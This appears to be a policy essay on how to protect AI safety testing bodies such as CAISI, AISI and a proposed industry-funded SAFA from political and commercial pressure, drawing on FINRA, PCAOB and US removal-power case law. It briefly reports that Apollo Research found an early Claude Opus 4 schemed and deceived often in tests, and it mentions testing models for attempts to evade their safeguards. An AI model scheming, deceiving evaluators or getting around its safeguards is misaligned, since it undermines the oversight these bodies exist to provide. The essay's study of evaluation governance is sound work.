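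The Commission has a decent case for keeping control. According to the 2026 amendments, it already supervises the largest online platforms, and a single enforcer can apply the platform and AI rules coherently to a chatbot built into a search engine. A separate agency would need years to recruit staff while companies released new models every few months. The Commission also has more weight than a new agency would in a dispute with a company the size of Google, and Parliament can question its commissioners and, as a last resort, remove them.

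EU law leaves room for an independent AI agency if its powers are specific enough. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that EU institutions may not hand broad discretionary powers to outside bodies, but it has since let agencies take binding decisions within clear limits. In 2024 the EU created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt that will directly supervise some of the riskiest financial companies and can fine them. Its leaders may not take instructions from the Commission or from governments.

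The argument for coherence applies mainly to fines and orders. Model evaluations don't have to be coordinated with platform rules or trade talks, and the Commission would find its fines easier to defend in Washington if an outside body had done the testing. The EU could gain some of this independence without a new agency by strengthening the scientific panel. Members could serve one longer, non-renewable term, receive pay for alerts they start themselves, and publish each alert after a fixed delay with the dangerous details removed. The Commission wrote most of the panel's current rules itself, so it could change them without waiting for Parliament, and a later Commission could reverse the changes in the same way.

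## An industry-funded AI standards body modelled on FINRA

An AI testing body could also operate outside government, with funding from the companies it tests. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a government-supervised version on 14 July 2026. Ten weeks later, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without government supervision. A President could not dismiss the head of either body, but the companies would be paying the people who judge their models.

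### What Hassabis proposed

In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asked the United States to set up a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The AI industry would provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power and specialists whom a government agency struggles to afford. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download.

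The body would classify a model as "Frontier-class" if it scored above a threshold on the body's benchmarks. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or try to get around their safeguards. Where security is at stake, it would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories. The leading companies would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train models on the questions.

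Hassabis also wants the body to gain powers beyond testing. Once its tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies.

Hassabis did not explain who would choose the board, who could remove its members, or whether the body would publish its results. Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, reported that Hassabis had already talked to the White House, European officials and rival companies, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published their own plans by 17 July. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, all three wanted independent testing and a US-led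 body but disagreed about Washington's role.

### How the government dropped out

Washington at first seemed likely to take part. On 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, says the draft stalled after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) notes that Zuckerberg had also reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything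 more.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a safety standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

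SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI already does some of this work for the government, but some members thought it lacked the resources to keep up. The reports did not list publishing test results among SAFA's functions. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, pointed out that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

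Membership was also unsettled. The group did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, but their models could come under the standards later if they crossed the capability threshold, which SAFA would set.

Candidates for the top posts included Sriram Krishnan, who had left the White House in June; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The group had not approached everyone on the list, though 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the group had asked Krishnan about becoming chief executive. The companies evidently care what the federal government thinks of the head, even though it would have no vote.

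On 29 September six companies, this time including Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It asks for robust internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets it as a decision to stick with self-regulation. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A moral commitment cannot be enforced in court. Certifying the auditors would be an obvious job for SAFA if it gets started.

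### What FINRA is

FINRA was formed in 2007, when the stockbrokers' own regulator merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Its authority comes from a 1938 law that let brokers police one another under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA writes rules for brokers, examines their books, and can fine or expel them. Because federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

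The government appoints none of FINRA's governors. Member firms elect seven of them to seats reserved for small, medium-sized and large firms, and the board appoints most of the others. Governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it.

The SEC has control over what FINRA does. Most new FINRA rules need the SEC's approval before they take effect, the SEC can amend existing ones, and firms that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC. The SEC can also remove FINRA's governors, but only for specified kinds of misconduct and after a hearing, under procedures similar to those described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010).

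A President who dislikes a FINRA rule has to work through the SEC, whose commissioners the President can replace at will. This is slower than dismissing the person who wrote the rule, and it leaves a public record because the SEC has to publish rule changes and invite comments.

### Alpine Securities and the limits on private power

Courts have long been wary of private bodies that hold government power. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and their miners fix wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a law that let producers propose coal prices, because a government commission made the final decision. FINRA's defenders rely on the 1940 ruling.

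Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, tested how far that defense goes. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged them unfair fees, and ordered its expulsion. Alpine appealed within FINRA. In 2023 FINRA accused it of more than 35,000 violations of an order to stop the misconduct and began a fast-track proceeding, in which an expulsion would take effect before SEC review.

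On 22 November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held by two votes to one that Alpine would probably win its argument that a private body may not put a firm out of business before the government agency above it has had a chance to review the decision. The court let the rest of the proceeding continue and did not decide whether FINRA's hearing officers must be appointed the way government officers are. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding, because he thought the hearing officers were probably exercising executive power without answering to the President. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

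The ruling was preliminary and concerned one penalty, but it fits the final stage of Hassabis's plan closely. If a model had to pass a private body's tests before release, a failing grade would keep it off the market, much as expulsion keeps a broker out of the industry. A government agency would probably have to review the grade before it took effect. Under *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President could generally remove that agency's leaders at will, so a President who wanted the model released could get the decision changed without removing any of the testers.

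A dispute over horse racing shows how much control courts may require a government agency to have over a private regulator. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write safety rules for the sport under FTC supervision. A federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down the arrangement in 2022 because the FTC could reject a rule that conflicted with the statute but could not change one it thought unwise. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to rewrite the rules.

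The companies' plan for SAFA avoids all of this by giving it no legal power. SAFA would need no supervisor, but a member that disliked its standards could leave.

### The audit regulator under pressure

After accounting scandals brought down Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a similar body with more government involvement, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It inspects and disciplines the firms that audit publicly traded companies. Congress modelled its structure on private regulators such as the New York Stock Exchange. The PCAOB is legally a nonprofit corporation, its staff are not federal employees, and it can pay them far more than the government does, which is much of what Hassabis wants for AI.

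The PCAOB's main difference from FINRA is that the SEC appoints its five members, to staggered five-year terms. Both sides in *Free Enterprise Fund* agreed that this made the PCAOB part of the government for constitutional purposes, whatever the statute called it. The same conclusion would apply to an AI body with a government-appointed board.

The case began when the PCAOB inspected Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada accounting firm, criticized its audits and opened an investigation. The firm sued. The SEC could remove a PCAOB member only for willful violations of the law, abuse of authority or an unjustified failure to enforce the rules, and everyone assumed that the President could remove an SEC commissioner only for cause. A President who thought a PCAOB member was neglecting the job could not remove the member unless the commissioners agreed, and could not dismiss the commissioners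 merely for disagreeing.

The justices held, by five votes to four, that two layers of protection from removal left the President unable to oversee people who enforce federal law. The Court struck down only the clause protecting the PCAOB's members and left the board's powers intact, so the SEC has been able to dismiss members at will since 2010.

The SEC has used that freedom under both parties. New SEC leadership replaced the whole board around the end of 2017, without formally dismissing anyone before the end of a term. In June 2021, less than two months after Gary Gensler became President Biden's SEC chair, the commission removed the PCAOB's chairman, William Duhnke, and said it would seek candidates for all five seats. Two Republican commissioners objected that the decision was hasty and would discourage good people from serving. Gensler's choice as chair, Erica Williams, raised penalties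 to record levels. In July 2025 she resigned at the request of Paul Atkins, whom Trump had appointed to run the SEC.

The same summer, the House passed a budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in that kind of bill. In January 2026 the SEC named a new PCAOB chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, a former partner at the accounting firm Ernst & Young, along with three other new members. The SEC also approved a 2026 budget for the board about a tenth smaller than the 2025 budget and roughly halved the chair's pay.

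The PCAOB kept inspecting auditors through all these changes, so at-will removal did not stop its routine work. But at-will removal did tie its leadership to elections. Since 2017, every change of party in the White House has brought a new chair, as one would expect at an ordinary government agency, even though the PCAOB is a private body whose board members serve five-year terms.

### Who pays, and what they can ask for

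FINRA and the PCAOB are both privately funded, but in ways that give individual firms little leverage. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, which are required to belong. The PCAOB charges registered auditors a fee, but most of its income comes from a levy on listed companies, whose investors the audits are meant to protect, so an auditor such as KPMG cannot cut the PCAOB's budget by complaining about an inspection.

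SAFA would start with three sponsors, any of which could leave. If they split a $120 million budget evenly, a company that left over an unfavorable report would take away $40 million, four times what CAISI gets in a year. That would give the head of SAFA a reason to soften such reports. Binding five-year funding contracts would help, as would a levy on the many businesses that buy AI services, though only a legislature could impose the levy.

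The revolving door is harder to fix with money. KPMG hired several people from the PCAOB who brought confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG partners used the lists to clean up the files in advance. The firm paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. An AI testing body's secret questions would be just as useful to a developer, and its staff would be among the few people developers most want to hire. One of SAFA's possible scientific advisers, Paul Christiano, already advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

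Private funding would not keep politicians out entirely either, because a President can pressure the sponsors, as the administration did with its export letter to Anthropic. Companies under such pressure have reason to prefer a tester that stays quiet about findings that would embarrass the White House, such as a dangerous flaw in a model the military uses. A senator or committee might at least ask questions on behalf of CAISI's staff, but Congress has no particular responsibility for a private body.

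Even so, a private tester has one advantage over a government one, because White House officials could not order it to stop issuing reports. They gave CAISI that order, and it stopped. The First Amendment would also protect a private organization if officials tried to punish it for publishing.

### The charge that it would be a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

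Private standards bodies have done what Gomez fears. In 1971 an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device was also vice-chair of the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He helped write a question to the committee, and its chair replied in the society's name that devices with a feature of a new rival's product did not meet the code. His firm's salespeople showed the reply to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, even though it was a nonprofit and had not meant to harm anyone.

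Hassabis answers the objection partly by exempting startups and academics whose models fall below the frontier, and by giving open-source developers seats on the board. The exemption is a real concession because it spares small companies the cost of testing when they could least afford it. It protects them less once they start to compete with the incumbents, because a company whose model crossed the threshold would face tests the incumbents had helped design. FINRA's reserved seats for small firms are a better safeguard than a promise of consultation, and a public process for appealing the threshold would be better still.

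Meta and Nvidia, the most prominent opponents of the White House draft, are among the largest companies in the world, so the division is not simply between large companies and small ones. Both have their own interests, since Meta was outside the founding group and a slowdown would cut demand for Nvidia's chips.

The coordinated slowdown poses the most serious antitrust problem, because the law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products. Brokers can follow common rules without much fear of antitrust suits because the SEC approves those rules. SAFA would lack that protection without government supervision. The Justice Department and the FTC, which could sue over a slowdown, both answer to the President, so a President who wanted AI companies to race ahead could stop them from slowing down together by threatening a lawsuit.

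*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would leave the companies less control. A federal regulator would set binding standards with advice from industry, government analysts and independent researchers, and could never lower them. That rule would limit backsliding under an industry-friendly administration, but it would also lock in mistakes, and the regulator's head would still be removable at will.

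### Evaluators that depend on an invitation

Nonprofit evaluators already work much as SAFA's testers would, and their record shows that an evaluator can refuse a company's money and still depend on the company. METR, a California research nonprofit whose founder, Beth Barnes, was on SAFA's list of possible advisers, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It still needs them to share unreleased models. When METR published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. Readers therefore knew about the condition, but not what the report would have contained without it.

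Companies sometimes publish unfavourable findings about their own models. In May 2025 Apollo Research, a British evaluator, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often in tests. Anthropic published that advice in its report on the model and released a later version. But the decision to publish was Anthropic's, and a company that had ignored the advice would have had less reason to publish it.

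Outside evaluators are also too few and too constrained to fill the gap alone. Brundage and co-authors (2026) argue that outsiders cannot reliably verify leading developers' safety claims, even though AI is becoming critical infrastructure. They point out that consumer products, company accounts and the food supply face more rigorous scrutiny.

SAFA could improve on this if its members agreed to equal terms for every evaluator, such as a minimum testing period, access to the model without its safeguards, and a right to publish after a fixed delay for security review. A company could then shorten one tester's access only by breaking a rule it had publicly signed. But the members could also use certification to control who counts as an evaluator. They might retaliate against an organization that had published an embarrassing report when its certificate came up for renewal, so the power to certify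 would have to rest with governors whom the companies neither choose nor pay directly.

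## What protected these bodies, what failed, and how an AI evaluation body could be built

The table compares the legal protections each body had, what people did to get around them, and what happened. It leaves out the EU's AI Office and the industry's planned SAFA because neither has yet faced a direct attack.

| Body | Formal protection | Lever used against it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
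| CAISI (US) | None in statute | Quick removal of a director, a pause on reports, cyber testing given to other agencies | Still testing, no permanent head |
| Federal Trade Commission | For-cause removal, five members, party limit | Dismissal without cause | Supreme Court upheld it |
| Federal Reserve | For-cause removal, 14-year terms, own income | Accusation of mortgage fraud | Governor still in office, second attempt under way |
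| National Transportation Safety Board | For-cause removal, duty to publish | Dismissal without cause | Trial court upheld it; reports continued |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Income outside the yearly budget | Acting director who requested no money | Courts restored the money, but much of the work stopped |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Four-year term, release calendar | Dismissal after weak job figures | Commissioner gone, figures continued |
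| National Science Board | Six-year staggered terms | Dismissal of every member by email | Board emptied |
| Copyright Office | None for its head | Dismissal by an acting Librarian | Head still in office during the lawsuit |
| Government Accountability Office | Only Congress can remove its head | Rejection of its findings, a White House aide nominated as head | Audits continue, nomination stalled |
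| AISI (UK) | None in statute | Ministers changed its remit and abolished its department; companies held back models | Still testing and publishing |
| Competition and Markets Authority (UK) | Listed grounds for removal | Pressure to resign | Chair left mid-term |
| Office for Budget Responsibility (UK) | MPs' consent to dismissal, duty to publish | Tax cuts announced without a forecast | Parliament closed the gap |
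| Hungary's data protection commissioner | Six-year term, EU guarantee of independence | Abolition of the office | Won in court, never reinstated |

### Where tenure failed and procedure held

A limit on the reasons for dismissal has kept only one of these officials in office, Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve. American courts refused to enforce the same kind of limit at the FTC and the NTSB. Hungary's parliament avoided its limit by abolishing the post, and the British competition chair resigned before ministers had to give grounds for dismissal. Even Cook has won so far because the President gave her no proper notice or chance to reply.

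Narrow procedural rules did better. Judges could enforce the words "shall transfer" at the CFPB without ruling on who controls executive power. Shira Perlmutter still runs the Copyright Office because of a dispute over which law covers acting officials. The BLS commissioner had no protection from dismissal, yet the bureau kept to its release calendar. Violations of such rules are easy to spot, but the rules are also easy to satisfy on a second attempt, as the White House's new case against Cook shows.

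CAISI's main problem was that officials bypassed it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline, and the center's director was reportedly briefed on what it could do. The results had little influence because no law required anyone to consider them. The President cannot dismiss the head of GAO, but GAO has a similar problem because the White House rejects its authority.

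The halt to CAISI's reports was also less complete than press accounts suggest. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says the center stopped publishing its research. But NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August, after the order to pause. Either the pause had exceptions or it ended for some reports. If the exceptions cover only foreign models, readers who see regular reports on Chinese models may assume that the lack of reports on American ones means no problems were found.

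### What studies of European regulators found

Thirteen cases, most of them American and recent, cannot show how much legal protection matters in general. Political scientists have compared larger numbers of regulators, mostly in Western Europe.

In *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, Gilardi (2005) scored the rules governing 106 regulators in 17 countries and seven fields, from electricity to food safety. The index of formal independence runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to five things: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control of money and staff, and its powers. About a fifth of the regulators scored zero because a ministry did the regulating itself. The highest score was 0.83.

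Removal protection, which has been disputed in American courts since 1935, counts for little in this index. A head scores 0 on the dismissal question if ministers can dismiss them at will, and 0.67 if ministers can do so only for reasons unrelated to policy. If the six questions about the head carry equal weight, that difference changes the total score by about 0.02.

Regulators of utilities scored about twice as high on formal independence as regulators of health, safety and the environment. Gilardi attributes this to governments' need to convince investors that the rules will not change once they have paid for a power station. AI safety regulators would probably belong to the less protected group. Gilardi also found less formal independence in countries with many veto players, meaning parties or institutions that can each block a change. Where policy is already hard to reverse, governments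 seem to feel less need to protect the regulator.

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, asked whether formal independence makes a difference in practice. They collected the tenures of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in the same 17 countries. They measured how often the chief executive changed and how often one left within six months of a change of government, then combined the two into a score for actual independence. The score had a standard deviation (typical spread) of 0.82.

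An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised that score by around 0.2, a quarter of the typical spread. The same increase in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, raised it by more than twice as much. Veto players also raised it. Hanretty and Koop call the effect of formal independence "only modest", but point out that a legislature can change a statute far more easily than it can improve a country's respect for law.

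Even the modest effect of formal independence is somewhat fragile. Hanretty and Koop found a simple correlation of 0.03 between formal and actual independence, and the link appeared only after they allowed for differences between countries. Gilardi's result suggests one reason, which is that countries with many veto players tend to write weaker protections but respect them anyway. The effect was also no longer statistically significant, even at the 10 percent level, when Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six.

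Turnover is also an imperfect measure of independence, because a chief executive who never annoys a minister can stay for years. The study checked the 26 who had served at least 12 years and found little sign of subservience. It also found few outright dismissals. More often, a chief executive resigned or the government declined to reappoint them. Britain's competition chair also left without a formal dismissal in 2025. A single non-renewable term prevents only refusals to reappoint. None of the agencies studied did only testing, and none was American.

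### What Congress can still write into law

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot give for-cause protection to the heads of agencies that enforce the law against private companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still take powers back from an agency, break it up, or require Senate confirmation for officials whom a department head could otherwise appoint. Congress can also set a quorum, require more than a bare majority for a decision, and prescribe the steps an agency must follow before it acts. Prescribing steps is the safest choice because the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of that kind.

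Requiring a quorum or supermajority to publish a tester's reports would make them easier to block. Congress could instead have each report come out on its due date unless four of five board members voted to hold it back. If a President emptied three seats, the two remaining members would not have enough votes to block a report.

Senate confirmation would have slowed the changes at the top of CAISI. It probably stopped a nominee who had talked of suspending the jobs report from leading the BLS, although the bureau then spent a year under an acting head. A statute should therefore name the senior career deputy as acting head and bar anyone else from serving in that role, because courts have let Presidents use the general law on acting officials even when an agency has its own rule.

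Congress cannot copy the British rule that a committee of MPs must consent to a dismissal. The Supreme Court rejected a Senate veto over removals in *Myers* (1926), and in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) it barred Congress from blocking executive decisions without passing a law.

### Dismissal

An evaluation body that only measures and reports has the best claim to for-cause protection in the United States, particularly if it reports to Congress. A court might still strike down the for-cause clause, so the statute should also include weaker protections that would survive such a ruling. The simplest is a fixed term. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026), a fixed term without a removal clause might discourage a dismissal but cannot prevent one. Such terms were already common before *Slaughter*, since only 16 of the 33 full-time federal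 boards counted in the report had a removal clause.

Congress could also require the President to give written reasons for removing the head of an AI evaluation body. It already does so for inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside departments. A President must give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one, and since 2022 the notice must include detailed reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without notice. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that this was illegal but did not reinstate them, because the President could send the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. A law for an AI evaluation body should let its head stay in office and keep publishing until the notice period ends. A month is enough to finish a report, and probably short enough for a court to accept.

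Strong tenure can keep a poor scientist in charge, so the permitted grounds for removal should include repeated failure to meet the body's own published testing standards, if an outside scientific review confirms the failure. Britain could combine that ground with the rule requiring MPs' consent.

### Silencing

American law already requires the government to publish science that a President may dislike. A 1990 statute requires a national climate assessment at least every four years. When the Bush administration missed the deadline in 2004, environmental groups sued, and in August 2007 a federal judge ordered it to publish by the end of May 2008, which it did. The first Trump administration released its assessment in 2018, on the day after Thanksgiving. In April 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the hundreds of authors working on the next assessment. The statute let a court end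 the delay, but it did not protect the people writing the report from dismissal.

The wording of a reporting duty affects whether courts can enforce it. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can compel only a specific action that the law requires. A duty to "report promptly on risks" would not qualify. A duty to state, within 45 days of finishing a test, whether the model crossed each listed threshold probably would. Staff cannot rely on the First Amendment instead, because *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) held that it does not protect what public employees say as part of their jobs.

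A fixed deadline will sometimes make a tester publish a wrong result, and a company will lose customers because of it. The company should see the draft first and have ten days to write a reply, which the tester must publish with the report. British inquiries already let people they criticize respond before publication, a practice called Maxwellisation. That practice helped delay the report on the Iraq war, so the ten-day limit is essential.

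The tester should also publish its methods, except for questions that would teach an attacker or help a developer cheat. CAISI's partners have shown that this is possible even when the government restricts reports. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemical risks, through its partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An outside laboratory could then repeat a random tenth of each year's evaluations and publish how often its results differed.

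### Classification

Classification is harder for Congress to control. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced the President's authority over military secrets to his role as commander in chief, so a statute probably cannot give a tester the final decision on what is classified. President Obama's 2009 classification order forbids officials to classify information just to prevent embarrassment, but a President can rewrite such an order. Under the June 2026 order on AI, the NSA director decides when it is appropriate to share classified assessments with developers and researchers (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

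The best available answer is to split each report in two. The law would require a short public statement of the model, the type of danger, the threshold and whether the tester had withheld anything. The details would go to congressional committees in a classified annex. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which includes some members appointed by congressional leaders, could review the annex but can only make recommendations. House and Senate rules also let each chamber vote to release classified information over a President's objection, though members rarely want to do so.

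Even a short statement could help an attacker by revealing which model to use. If the company runs the model on its own servers, the tester can delay the statement for a few weeks while engineers fix the model. Engineers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, and a public warning about such a model might do more harm than good until laboratories that make DNA to order have tightened their screening. A longer delay would be reasonable in that case, as long as someone outside the department approves it and the law sets a final date.

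### Money, duties and staff

Congress can give a testing body several years' funding in automatic installments, though a later Congress can take the money back. CAISI's current funding is less secure than its $10 million appropriation suggests, because part of it is a loan awarded by executive officials. According to Transformer, the center has about $15 million this year, made up of the appropriation and half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pool for upgrading computer systems. Multi-year funding reduces Congress's control over spending, so GAO should audit it every year and the committee should hold a public hearing on the audit.

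Listing the body's duties in its statute would help prevent transfers like the one that gave CAISI's cyber testing to the NSA and others. Courts can sometimes stop a transfer even without such a list. Judge Denise Casper blocked the Federal Labor Relations Authority from taking over cases that its career employees had handled, calling the change arbitrary and capricious (Wagner, 2026, *Judge halts Trump administration effort to exert political control over union elections*). She relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not cover the President, so a transfer by executive order would be much harder to challenge.

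The statute should let other agencies test models too, since the NSA, for example, knows more about cyberattacks. But it should require the evaluation body to keep testing, even if that duplicates some work. The House bill to write CAISI into law orders a study of moving it out of NIST. Transformer reports that some legislators have considered the Energy Department, which has supercomputers, or the State or War Department, because Commerce's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. Each of those departments has interests of its own, and a move would do little to make CAISI independent if the new department's secretary could still stop a report.

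For now, career staff have stronger legal protection than agency heads. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the Justice Department had illegally fired Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor and the daughter of a former FBI director. He rejected the claim that the Constitution lets an administration fire career employees for any reason (Sisak, Tucker and colleagues, 2026, *Judge: Trump DOJ illegally fired ex-FBI director's daughter*). Accepting that claim, he wrote, would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). The question is still open in other courts, and another judge let a similar lawsuit go ahead in early December (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

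Individual lawsuits do not stop a mass layoff quickly. A law passed after Hurricane Katrina offers a better model, because it bars the homeland security secretary from substantially reducing the capability of FEMA, the disaster agency. In September 2026 a judge held that a plan to cut FEMA's workforce in half violated the protections Congress had written for the agency (Williams, 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half*). A similar clause for an AI evaluation body should protect its ability to carry out listed evaluations rather than a fixed number of jobs, since software may soon do much of the testing. GAO could check every two years whether the remaining posts are still useful.

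### Losing access to models

To stop developers from withholding models, Congress could require every company that sells AI to the government to give the tester access to its models before release, on equal terms and for a minimum number of days. This would cover most leading American developers without requiring a license. But companies that do not want government customers could still refuse access, and the President's officials would still run the purchasing.

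A legal right to demand access would be stronger, but a regulator should hold it, for the constitutional reasons raised in the NTSB case. The right would need some care with trade secrets, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets after promising to keep them. The statute creating the right should therefore say from the start that test results belong to the public and the company's own data do not. The tester should log who handles company data. It should also bar its staff from joining a developer for a year or two after leaving, though this bar will deter some recruits.

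Having more than one evaluator would help with access and with most of the other threats. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), written after *Slaughter*, proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit private auditors, collect fees from participating companies and choose which auditor examines which company. A company then could not hire a friendlier auditor or punish a strict one by withholding the next contract. The clearinghouse would be under the President's influence, and companies could choose not to join. It would work best alongside a government tester and a small technical office in Congress, because a White House could not then silence all three with one order.

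Three evaluators would compete for the same few hundred specialists, and companies would complain about repeated tests. The evaluators could share equipment and basic results while keeping separate staff and authority to publish. Congress should schedule an outside review of the whole arrangement every four or five years, but the law should stay in force if Congress does nothing after a review.

### One dangerous finding under American and British law

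Suppose a government tester examines a chatbot with 60 million users. Thirty volunteers with no biology training use the chatbot to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure, and 11 complete it. Of 30 volunteers who have only a search engine, two succeed. If the chatbot made no difference, a gap that large would occur in about one in a hundred trials. The company that makes the chatbot is about to open a large data center. The government objects to publishing the report because it would frighten people and might help terrorists.

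Under current American law, if CAISI's director brings a finding to the commerce secretary, the secretary can tell the director to wait. Nothing requires a report by any date, and a director who insists on publishing can be fired the same day. Whistleblower law protects an employee who reveals a substantial danger to public health, but not one who gives classified information to the press. The President can now also fire, without cause, the officials who hear whistleblowers' complaints.

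The government could act on the finding if it wanted to, as it did with its June export letter to Anthropic, but no one outside the administration can make it send another such letter. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the June letter also barred foreign nationals from using the two models, and the company shut off all access.

With the protections described above, the tester would have announced the evaluation when it began. On day 1 after the tests end, the company gets the results and starts on a fix. On day 20 the President gives notice that he is dismissing the director, who stays for 30 more days. The public statement comes out on day 45. If the President classifies the statement, the committees still receive the annex, and everyone can see that the promised statement is missing.

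Researchers could then sue, but the climate case took about nine months to reach an order, and by then the company might have replaced the chatbot twice. A technical office in Congress could act sooner because the chatbot is already on sale. It could buy access and repeat the trial in a few weeks, unless the company closed the office's accounts.

In Britain today, AISI's directors would take the finding to the technology minister. If the minister refused to publish it, MPs could call the directors to give evidence, but under government guidance civil servants who do so should speak for their ministers. The company might reveal the problem itself. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models have listed weaknesses that AISI found. Ministers have no general power to take the chatbot off the market, so AISI's report might be the only pressure on the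 company.

Parliament could give AISI's directors much firmer protection than Congress could. Under a law based on the Office for Budget Responsibility, a finding would automatically trigger a report, a security reviewer would have two weeks to remove dangerous passages, and a judge would settle disputes about the cuts. A minister would need a committee of MPs to agree before dismissing the directors.

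A determined government could still change the law, but it would have to do so in public, and the House of Lords can delay most bills until long after the report was due, for about a year. The report would have most effect abroad, since the EU's AI Office can order a model off the market in 27 countries. British law should therefore let AISI send its results to foreign regulators without asking a minister each time.

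### Should a regulator have less insulation than a tester?

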